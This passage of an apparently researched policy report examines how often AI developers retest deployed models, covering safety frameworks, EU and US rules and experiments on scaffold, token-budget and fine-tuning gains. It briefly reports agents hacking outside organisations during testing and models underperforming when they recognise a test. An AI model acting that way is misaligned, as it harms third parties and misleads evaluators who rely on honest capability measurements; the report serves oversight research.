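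Other developers also define this danger by the pace of their own work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes OpenAI's threshold as a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic uses two tests. The first is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether AI progress, for reasons that plausibly include automated research, has reached twice the speed of the fastest extended progress seen before AI contributed much.

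A developer that measures research ability this way gets evidence continuously and does not need an interval between tests, but the evidence can come late. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google set the lower research threshold at a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 removed "can" and the doubling. A model now crosses that threshold only after the acceleration has happened, so any warning has to come from the alert threshold set below it. Anthropic's wording covers a doubling that the company observes or expects, which allows it to act earlier. In both cases, only the company can see most of the data.

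### How the twelve frameworks scored on frequency

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including how often the company promised to repeat its evaluations. For full marks on that criterion, a framework had to include a process for regular retesting with the strongest elicitation, at intervals set by both time and growth in training compute, and give clear reasons for those intervals. The table shows each company's score on that criterion, its score for how well it argued that its elicitation matches what attackers could do, and its framework's overall score.

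| Developer | Evaluation frequency | Elicitation | Whole framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 75% | 34% |
| Naver | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 18% |
| G42 | 50% | 50% | 24% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 90% | 33% |
| Meta | 0% | 50% | 21% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 16% |
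| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The median score for frequency is 5%, and half of the companies made no commitment that earned any credit. The others chose different mechanisms: Microsoft committed to a test every six months, G42 promised to give its leadership detailed evaluation results at least every six months, and Magic relied on a trigger, a score of 50% on a coding benchmark.

Naver promised quarterly tests but gave no sign that its testers would try as hard as an attacker. OpenAI described its elicitation better than anyone else but did not commit to a testing frequency. OpenAI's omission is probably less serious than Naver's for a newly released model, but it becomes more serious the longer the model stays in use.

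These scores measure what a document contains, not whether the company followed it or whether the interval was a good one. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement and disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. More importantly, the two best scores are out of date. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the fourfold and six-month triggers, and Naver has replaced the text that earned its 90%.

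Naver's quarterly goal was unusual because it applied specifically to the risk of losing control of its systems. According to Zhu, version 2.0 of the framework, published in 2026, has no such goal and instead provides for an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Naver's press release described the change as replacing a single performance-based criterion with separate ones for context, use case and impact. The new criteria may well be better for deciding which products need attention, but they don't determine when the next test is due.

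SaferAI scored OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI's six-month rule for updating its report comes from a newer framework. Zhu notes that OpenAI added a footnote to the second version of the Preparedness Framework saying that if a model was below the High threshold, versions that are fine-tuned, compressed, or distilled (smaller models trained using the original) will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This is usually a safe assumption for compressed copies, but it is riskier for fine-tuned ones because fine-tuning can draw more ability out of a model.

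### How much of the change the companies announced

The companies' own announcements left out much of this. Zhu collected all the public versions of the twelve developers' frameworks that could be found. Seven developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across their twelve pairs of consecutive versions, recording whether each new version kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed a commitment, and which commitments it added. A change counted as material if it affected, for instance, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company. Zhu then checked whether the company's own changelog or announcement disclosed each material change.

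Eight of the twelve pairs came with such an account. In those eight, 64% of material changes were "silent" by a strict standard, meaning the account did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. The figure was 30% by a lenient standard, which counts a change as silent only if the account did not mention the relevant group of commitments at all.

For triggers and thresholds, the two figures were 60% and 18%, based on 60 changes. The 18% is the lowest lenient rate among the nine categories Zhu examined. Companies therefore usually told readers that something about their triggers had changed, but in about two cases out of five they did not say what. Google, for example, described its critical levels as "sharpened" when it announced version 3.0, although it had removed the only number in the research threshold. Microsoft reported "adjusting" how often it discusses improvements to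 its framework, but it had changed the interval from every six months to at least every twelve months. xAI published no account of any of its revisions, including one that replaced a numerical limit on a model's dishonesty with a general criterion.

Across all categories, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Zhu measured how tightly a commitment binds the company, and a company can loosen a commitment while improving its testing. Anthropic's move from three months to six counts as a weakening even if its tests improved as much as it hoped. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened when it had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but the share is still 70% without those cases. However, Google's most recent revision strengthened ten commitments and weakened six.

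Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules, made the final decisions and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the first round of coding and all of the independent checks, so no second person has confirmed the results. The models' coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material and on its direction. It matched much less well on whether a company had announced the change, with agreement scores of about 0.6, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. The strict rate and the direction of change are therefore the more dependable results. One disputed case was Anthropic's missing compute trigger, which Zhu first recorded as removed without notice. On review, Zhu changed this to weakened and partly announced, because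 the new reporting schedule could count as the trigger's replacement.

### Separate calendars for separate risks

No developer appears to have published a separate calendar for each risk domain. Naver came closest with its goal of testing for loss of control every quarter, but has dropped it. Google promises periodic reviews of misalignment risk once a model is good enough at understanding its situation and avoiding oversight, but does not say how often. Anthropic's off-cycle rules distinguish between types of risk, but they apply when certain events occur, and its regular reports cover every domain at once.

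Developers recognise that dangers develop at different speeds. In explaining how tightly it will guard the weights of a model that is dangerously good at manipulation, Google says that this kind of harm builds up relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. For cyber risks it cites the prospect of automated defences, and for biological and similar weapons the difficulty of building defences. Google uses these considerations to choose security levels, but they are also the ones that would determine a separate testing schedule for each domain.

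The companies have not explained why they stop there. They may lack good estimates of how fast each risk changes, or find that running all the tests together saves enough work to justify a single schedule. The law may also discourage precise promises, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. The law cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic lengthened its interval more than a year before the California law took effect in January 2026. One company has published an account of using a uniform three-month schedule, which it found too demanding, but nobody has published an account of how separate schedules worked.

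## What laws and codes require after release

The rules that developers cannot revise themselves come mainly from the European Union and three American states. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate those models and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced abilities. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the Act is vague about how to do this. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice gives the detail, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the chapter in full.

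CSET says regulators will presume that a developer who follows the voluntary code complies with the Act. But *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the code's objectives, under which following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Developers who don't sign the code have to comply with the Act in another way.

### Light tests at trigger points

Measure 1.2 comes closest to a rule in the code on how often to re-evaluate a model. While a model is on the market, its developer must run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points the developer chooses. The code suggests basing these on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute, or affordances, such as the tools the model can use. The developer must describe and justify its choice of trigger points in a framework it gives to the AI Office.

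Larch's developer could promise a quick run on the practice networks every two months and whenever it connects Larch to a new tool. It could also define every trigger by training compute, but Larch's training is finished, so no trigger would ever be met. It would then be up to the AI Office to reject the justification.

These tests don't have to meet the code's standards for a full assessment, which include elicitation at least as good as a likely attacker's. A light test with a weak scaffold could therefore miss the drift it was meant to catch. Developers must also monitor their models after release, take account of serious incidents, and carry out a broader or full assessment if the results show that one is needed.

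Independent evaluators can do some of the retesting. Measure 3.5 requires developers to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable released version of a model and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. With some exceptions, a developer cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators can set their own timetable, so they may notice a change that the developer's triggers missed.

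### What sets off a full reassessment

In a full assessment, developers identify the risks, analyse them with model evaluations and other evidence, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. They do this before release and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires them to update the Model Report, in which they explain to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable.

An update is due when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The code's examples include material changes in what the model can do, new uses or integrations, and advances in evaluation methods. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even if they involved a similar model from another company. For example, if one developer's agent breaks into a computer system, a competitor with a similar model could have to reassess it.

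The developer can also set its own triggers, because each report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the report's reasoning would fail. For example, Larch's developer might list "any public scaffold that gets Larch into 16 networks". If the developer deliberately changes Larch, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. In other cases, it must finish within a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem.

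Measure 7.6 also sets a fixed deadline for a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer must send the AI Office an updated report on each of them at least every six months, based on the results of a full assessment. Developers need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". If Larch's developer can show that its biology results from January still hold in July, it can use them again. The six-month deadline therefore applies to reassessing and reporting, and new tests are required only where the old results no longer hold.

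The deadline stops applying once a model is no longer among its developer's most capable, however many people still use it. The code does not specify how many models count as "amongst" the most capable. A developer that releases a better model every five months might never have to make a scheduled update for any of its models.

### The three exemptions

Even a developer's best model is exempt from the six-month update in three cases. One is when the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. For example, a model called Larch that came out on 1 January would be due for an update on 1 July, but it would be exempt if its successor were planned for 25 July. The exemption saves staff from preparing two large assessments at once, and the successor needs a full one anyway. But tests of the successor will not show whether users have learned to do more with Larch. If Larch then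 drops out of the developer's top group of models, it never gets its scheduled update.

A developer can also skip the update if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk the developer has identified. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The newer model must score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk.

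This comparison is poor at detecting elicitation drift. A better scaffold may raise both models' abilities by the same amount, so the two still match even though both have become more dangerous. If the developer then finds that the reference model is no longer safe, it has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

The remaining exemption applies when the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioral tendencies) and affordances have not changed since the last report. It matters most for elicitation drift, because it is unclear whether a model has changed when only the software around it has changed.

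### Better scaffolds around unchanged weights

Suppose a third party publishes a scaffold in March that raises Larch's score from 10 networks to 18. If Larch's developer has not modified the model, can the developer say in July that nothing has changed?

On a narrow reading it can, since the stranger altered neither the weights nor the product. Other parts of the chapter support a broader reading. Measure 7.6 lists extra tools and more computing power as ways a model's capabilities or affordances can change, and the glossary treats a model with different tools as a different version. The glossary's definition of elicitation supports both readings. It describes elicitation as work to "enhance" a model's capabilities, which implies that Larch has changed, but the aim is to measure the full range Larch can probably reach, so the ability may already have been there. Under the code, developers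 should interpret uncertain text in light of the code's aim of assessing and reducing risk, which favours a retest.

The exemption also requires that capabilities have not changed, even slightly, whereas the event-based rule concerns capabilities that have changed "materially". OpenAI's own six-month rule is looser than the exemption because it allows for small changes.

If the developer does qualify, the exemption removes only the six-month deadline. The event-based duty still applies, and the March scaffold fits at least one of its examples, an advance that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation. That example also covers any development suggesting that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, so it would apply if Larch's testers discovered that their own scaffold had been stopping Larch after thirty steps.

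But the scaffold has to undermine the case for Larch's safety, and the developer has to know about it. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. If the new scaffold had raised Larch's score only to 13, below the alarm at 16, the developer could fairly say that its margin already covered the gain. Larch's score with the scaffold is 18, which is above the alarm. But the developer cannot know whether the score is 13 or 18 without running the scaffold, and the event-based rule does not require a full assessment until there are grounds for one.

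Whether anyone retests Larch therefore depends on the light tests and the monitoring. A developer with a time-based trigger would probably find the problem at its next light test, provided the test used the new scaffold. A developer that tests only when it changes the model itself would have to learn of the problem from monitoring, for which the code suggests methods such as watching software repositories and public forums. The code doesn't guarantee that anybody will notice the scaffold, though it gives good reasons to retest Larch once somebody has.

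### Forecasts and deadlines that differ by risk

The code requires information that a developer could use to schedule tests separately for each risk, though it doesn't set separate schedules itself. Developers must define measurable capability tiers for four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer must estimate in its framework when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions.

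Suppose Larch is its developer's most capable model. The developer estimates a 10% chance of passing the next cyber tier within 6 months and a 10% chance of passing the next biology tier within 18 months. It needs two months to put safeguards in place. If it accepts a 10% risk of being late, it can use 6 and 18 months in the buffer rule instead of B × d. Subtracting the two months gives a cyber test every 4 months and a biology test every 16 months.

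These forecasts mostly describe the frontier, because the first model to pass the next tier will usually be a new one. That makes the intervals conservative for Larch, provided the forecasts allow for drift as well as new models. The chance that Larch crosses a tier by those dates is then no higher than the chance that at least one of the developer's models does.

The forecasts are much less useful once Larch's successor has reached a cyber tier that Larch has not. The code then requires an estimate only for the tier above the successor's, so developers don't have to estimate when better scaffolds will enable Larch to reach the lower tier. The estimates may also be old, because although developers must keep their frameworks up to date, the fixed deadline for reviewing them is 12 months. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, cyber ability would double about two and a half times between reviews.

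Deadlines for incident reports also depend on the harm. Under Measure 9.3, the time starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model led to the harm.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
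| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the developer resolves the incident, it must update the report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. These deadlines determine how soon the AI Office learns of harm and don't depend on how fast each of the model's abilities grows. Reporting can still lead to retesting, because a serious incident can require a full reassessment. This works better for cyberattacks, which tend to leave a visible victim, than for manipulation, which may cause harm gradually without any single event to report.

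### Three state laws in the United States

California's SB 53 sets yearly, quarterly and event-based duties. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. It must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

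None of this requires a developer to retest an unmodified deployed model. The quarterly summaries concern use inside the company and need only cover assessments it has done. A scaffold built by a third party is not a new version of the model, and the developer explains in its own framework when a modification is large enough to count. Because the law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a company has a legal duty to retest every six months only if it has promised to do so.

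New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than California's usual deadline. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of these requirements in itself obliges anyone to retest a deployed model, but an auditor could find that a developer had skipped a retest it had promised.

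METR (2025) wrote a sample framework that draws mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. If a company used one document to comply with both, any trigger points it wrote for the EU could become enforceable in California too.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order corrective measures. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025, enforcement begins only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

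The Commission can also retest a deployed model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand any access that the developer's own employees have, including to the weights, and make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the risks from a model change significantly. The regulation sets no schedule for such tests, and the Commission could not run many of them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. The experts who led drafting of the chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit.

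So far the AI Office has mostly requested information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most capable models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital, a certification firm, says the Commission is looking at what access outside evaluators get, what developers do about the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. The answers could show whether developers can notice elicitation drift.

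The best-known case concerns models still in testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked into outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A decision on that point would clarify developers' duties before release, but not when a released model must be tested again.

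The AI Office does not appear to have published guidance on when a new scaffold or evaluation method calls for an updated Model Report, so for now each developer has to decide for itself whether a better scaffold counts as a change. At a meeting with the code's signatories in July, the office explained how data on how deployed models are used can supplement tests done before release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The European Commission has called its regulatory thinking on AI agents, which are models running inside scaffolds, "only preliminary". The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, which would put the first review in mid-2027.

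## Experiments that draw more ability from an unchanged model

Unless better scaffolds add a lot of ability, it matters little whether they should count as changes to a model. To measure the effect, several groups have started from the same released weights and varied the prompts, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning or token budget. Some found very large gains. But most of these experiments compare a weak set-up with a strong one at a single point in time, so they show how much a poor test can miss, not how fast a model's usable ability rises after release.

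Let M be the score a model gets in its release test, U₀ the score that the best techniques available that day would have produced, and Uₜ the score that people can get from the same model t months later. Then:

Uₜ − M = (U₀ − M) + (Uₜ − U₀)

Here U₀ − M is the initial gap, which comes from weak testing, and Uₜ − U₀ is elicitation drift. Suppose Larch got into 10 networks in its release test, could have got into 15 with the best scaffold then available, and can get into 18 with the best scaffold a year later. The initial gap is five networks and the drift is three networks a year. A developer who compared only the 10 and the 18 would put the drift at eight networks a year and test too often. The developer would also misjudge the starting point. If the alarm is set at 16 networks, Larch was already only one short at release and reached it after four months. Stronger testing before release can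 close the initial gap, and only drift requires repeated tests.

Testers can't completely close the gap between a model's measured ability and what it can actually do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that there is always another way to raise a model's score, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. It suggests matching the effort that a motivated bad actor would make. Large gaps are common when testers make much less effort than that. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with them. A model may also underperform because it recognises that it is being tested.

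### Measuring gains in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring a technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. This gives a common unit for techniques whose score increases can't be compared directly, such as a new prompt that raises a mathematics score by 10 points and a web browser that raises a general-knowledge score by 5.

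One example is Toolformer, a fairly small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, it beat GPT-3, a model trained with about 20 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. On general question answering, Toolformer beat a different model trained with seven times its compute, which shows only that the gain was more than 7. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

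Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. A technique equivalent to a twentyfold increase would have exceeded the sixfold safety buffer in Anthropic's first policy, at least for the skill it improved.

The review's figures are rough historical estimates. Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers rather than running experiments, and many of those papers were written by the technique's own developers, who had reason to show it at its best. Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains could also be very narrow. Fine-tuning a model on human examples and preferences improved its ability to follow instructions as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but it brought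 no gain on many other language tests.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work through a problem step by step, is a good example of real drift. Researchers published it in 2022, and people could then use it on existing large models without further training. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 9 on many tests. That jump is unlikely to happen again, because developers now train their models to reason step by step before release. The 2023 figures may therefore overstate what users can add to a current model.

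Nobody appears to have repeated the review with controlled experiments on recent models, but *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the research institute MIRI, estimates that a developer who trains a model with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using about 25 times as much compute when running it. At that rate, raising a token budget 20-fold has a compute-equivalent gain of about 8.5. The rate varies between tasks, and MIRI found that performance stops improving beyond a certain budget, which has grown over time.

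### Larger budgets in cyber tests

The largest recent gains come from letting a model work for longer. AISI keeps its cap of 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models released at different times, although its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on whole networks, and expects that recent models would do even better with more.

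A token cap affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a human expert needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With the 2.5-million-token cap, every model would have failed, and a tester could easily have concluded that none was able to complete it.

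AISI and the security company Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets on their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models improved too, but levelled off sooner. Before November 2025, extra budget mostly did not help, because models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. AISI later estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the strongest models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in that set takes an expert 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

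Newer models do not always benefit more from a larger budget. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that the oldest and newest of five models stopped improving before the budget ran out, while the models in between were still improving. The oldest probably could not get any further, and the newest had already completed most of the steps. If this pattern is general, testing with a tight budget most underestimates models that can do parts of a long attack but rarely finish it. Such models are also likely to be close to a capability threshold.

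Nearly all of this is an initial gap, because a criminal group could have afforded the extra tokens at release-day prices.

Falling prices could still cause drift at much larger budgets. One model's time horizon rose by 2.6 doublings when AISI increased its budget 20-fold, or about 0.6 doublings each time the budget doubled. If that rate continued, the price of running the model halved every year, and attackers kept spending the same amount, the model's time horizon would double about every 20 months. With a buffer of one doubling and a month to react, the developer could wait 19 months between tests. If the price fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found for AI in general, the horizon would double every 5.4 months and the developer could wait only 4.4 months. However, the price of running one particular model probably falls more slowly.

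### The same model in different scaffolds

Software engineering has the most data on scaffolds, because many teams have tried the same models on the same problems. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with solutions checked by automated tests. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on coding tasks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models in both a coding scaffold and a general-purpose one. The table shows each model's lowest and highest score across scaffolds.

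| Model | Lowest | Highest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 63.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 12% | 46% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 68% | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |

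GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are fairly recent, and each lost 34 points in the general-purpose scaffold, so an unsuitable scaffold can evidently still hide much of what a good model can do. The bottom row is only weak evidence that scaffolds matter less for newer models, because it combines two models and its scores are so high that a better scaffold has little room to help.

The differences are much smaller when all the scaffolds are good. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher retested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, the coding products their developers had built for them. METR normally uses simpler scaffolds, and critics suspected that these made its estimates too low. When the researcher resampled the results many times, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so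 in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

METR's test was limited because it used the ordinary GPT-5 instead of the version OpenAI had trained for Codex. The researcher doubted that the Codex version would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would use up a one-doubling buffer. The test also had the model work alone, while people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

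*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) likewise found little gain. It ran three models in three scaffolds. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 percentage points. The third model did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the others. Across 642 tasks, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success and the choice of model explained 2.7%. But one model used from 1.3 million to 2.6 million tokens per solved task, depending on the scaffold. A retest that only counted successes would miss this difference, even though an attacker with a fixed budget could make twice as many attempts by using the most efficient scaffold instead of the least efficient.

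Gundlach, Brown and colleagues sometimes found far larger savings. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and in the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They compared against one general-purpose scaffold, so the savings would have been smaller against a better one.

Estimates of how much scaffolds matter vary with the data. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) attributes 38% of the variation in coding ability across 166 runs to the scaffold. That share falls to 14% in a smaller set where every model ran in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold was used with at least two models, which makes it easier to separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) shows how unreliable a small comparison can be. Switching scaffolds changed GPT-4o's score on customer-service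 tasks by 27 percentage points, but there were only 15 tasks, and single-trial noise was about 13 points.

A developer can't add a fixed allowance for better scaffolds, because the same scaffold may improve one model's results and worsen another's. In *Model or Scaffold?*, a scaffold made by the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result and GPT-4o one of its worst. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on which models are best, with a higher score meaning closer agreement. The score was 0.85 for reproducing scientific results from code and only 0.15 for using websites. If a new scaffold makes one model much better at using websites, the developer of a different model learns little about its own model and needs to test it with that scaffold.

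### Fine-tuning in biology and cybersecurity

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They fine-tuned near-final versions of it for biology and for cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

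Scores rose substantially on many biology tests, mostly because the retrained model no longer refused questions and could browse the web. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Testing only the ordinary product would have initially left a very large gap between the measured ability and what the model could do, but OpenAI closed much of it by retraining the model before release.

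Retraining the model for cybersecurity had little effect. Scores on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It had never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it rarely used the browser. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up too early. Other attempts to improve its cyber scores added no more than four percentage points.

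Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, found much larger cyber gains on easier tasks. An openly available coding model initially solved 58% of a set of security puzzles written for high-school students. Using eight hours of computing on one high-end chip, which cost less than $36, they improved its performance by more than 40% over that baseline without help from people or stronger models. Additional spending brought smaller gains. The gains were much larger where the model could restart from the same position after a failure. A real network may lock an account or raise an alarm after a failed attempt, so the gain in an actual attack could be smaller.

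These results can be reconciled if how much ability people can add after release depends on how capable the model already is, as well as on the domain. Wei and colleagues' model could already solve their puzzles some of the time, and more computing made it succeed more often. The simulated networks were beyond gpt-oss, and extra training did not make up for its weakness at long tasks. By 2026, stronger models could do long tasks, and AISI found that bigger budgets helped them a great deal. A retesting interval that suited cyber in 2025 could therefore be too long for a model released a year later.

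### Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates it

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning reveals abilities a model already had or gives it new ones. The answer affects how often a developer needs to retest. If fine-tuning only reveals abilities, a thorough tester could in principle find them before release. If it adds new ones, testing before release can't establish the most the model will later be able to do, and the risk may grow whenever someone publishes better training data.

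In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can already produce in practice with a realistic number of attempts and amount of computing. Training that makes those behaviours more frequent is elicitation, and training that adds new behaviours to the set is creation, whichever method the developer uses. Li and Liu consider too simple the common view that training on examples teaches a model to imitate, while reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, lets it discover something new.

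The mathematics shows how large an improvement elicitation alone can produce. Suppose training rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its original behaviour. For two possible answers, a and b, the odds of getting a instead of b change as follows:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + (Rₐ − R_b)/β

Rₐ and R_b are the rewards for the two answers, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. If Larch finds the right approach once for every 99 times it takes the wrong one, the logarithm of the old odds is −4.6. A reward advantage of 4.6β then makes the two approaches equally common. If Larch finds the right approach only once in a million attempts, the advantage has to be 13.8β, only three times as large. An ability too rare to appear in an ordinary test can therefore become reliable after training.

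But the training can only reward a success that occurs, and Larch may never complete an attack that needs a long series of unlikely steps. New tools, new information or examples from a stronger model might let Larch complete it, and Li and Liu would count that as creation. Progress at the frontier can also add to drift, because each new model can produce better training data for older ones with open weights. Users of a closed model can fine-tune it only if the developer offers that service, so the developer can monitor or restrict what they do.

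A tester can look for rare abilities by making many attempts. If Larch fails all 300 attempts at a task, the tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. The rate could still be one in a thousand, which fine-tuning might raise. The result also depends on the token budget. A task that needs 30 million tokens will fail in a test that stops at 2.5 million, so an ability found later could seem new only because the earlier test stopped too soon.

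Li and Liu offer a way to think about the problem but no single method for measuring accessible support. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the difference between teaching and elicitation more formally and describes this distinction as essential for evaluating capabilities. Until testers have a reliable measure, a cautious developer of an open-weight model would treat a large improvement from fine-tuning as evidence that further improvement is possible.

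### Scores from the same model at different dates

To measure drift directly, researchers would need to test the same weights at several dates, using the best techniques available each time. No published study appears to have done this for a dangerous capability. Gundlach and colleagues say their data cover too little time to show whether scaffolds have improved.

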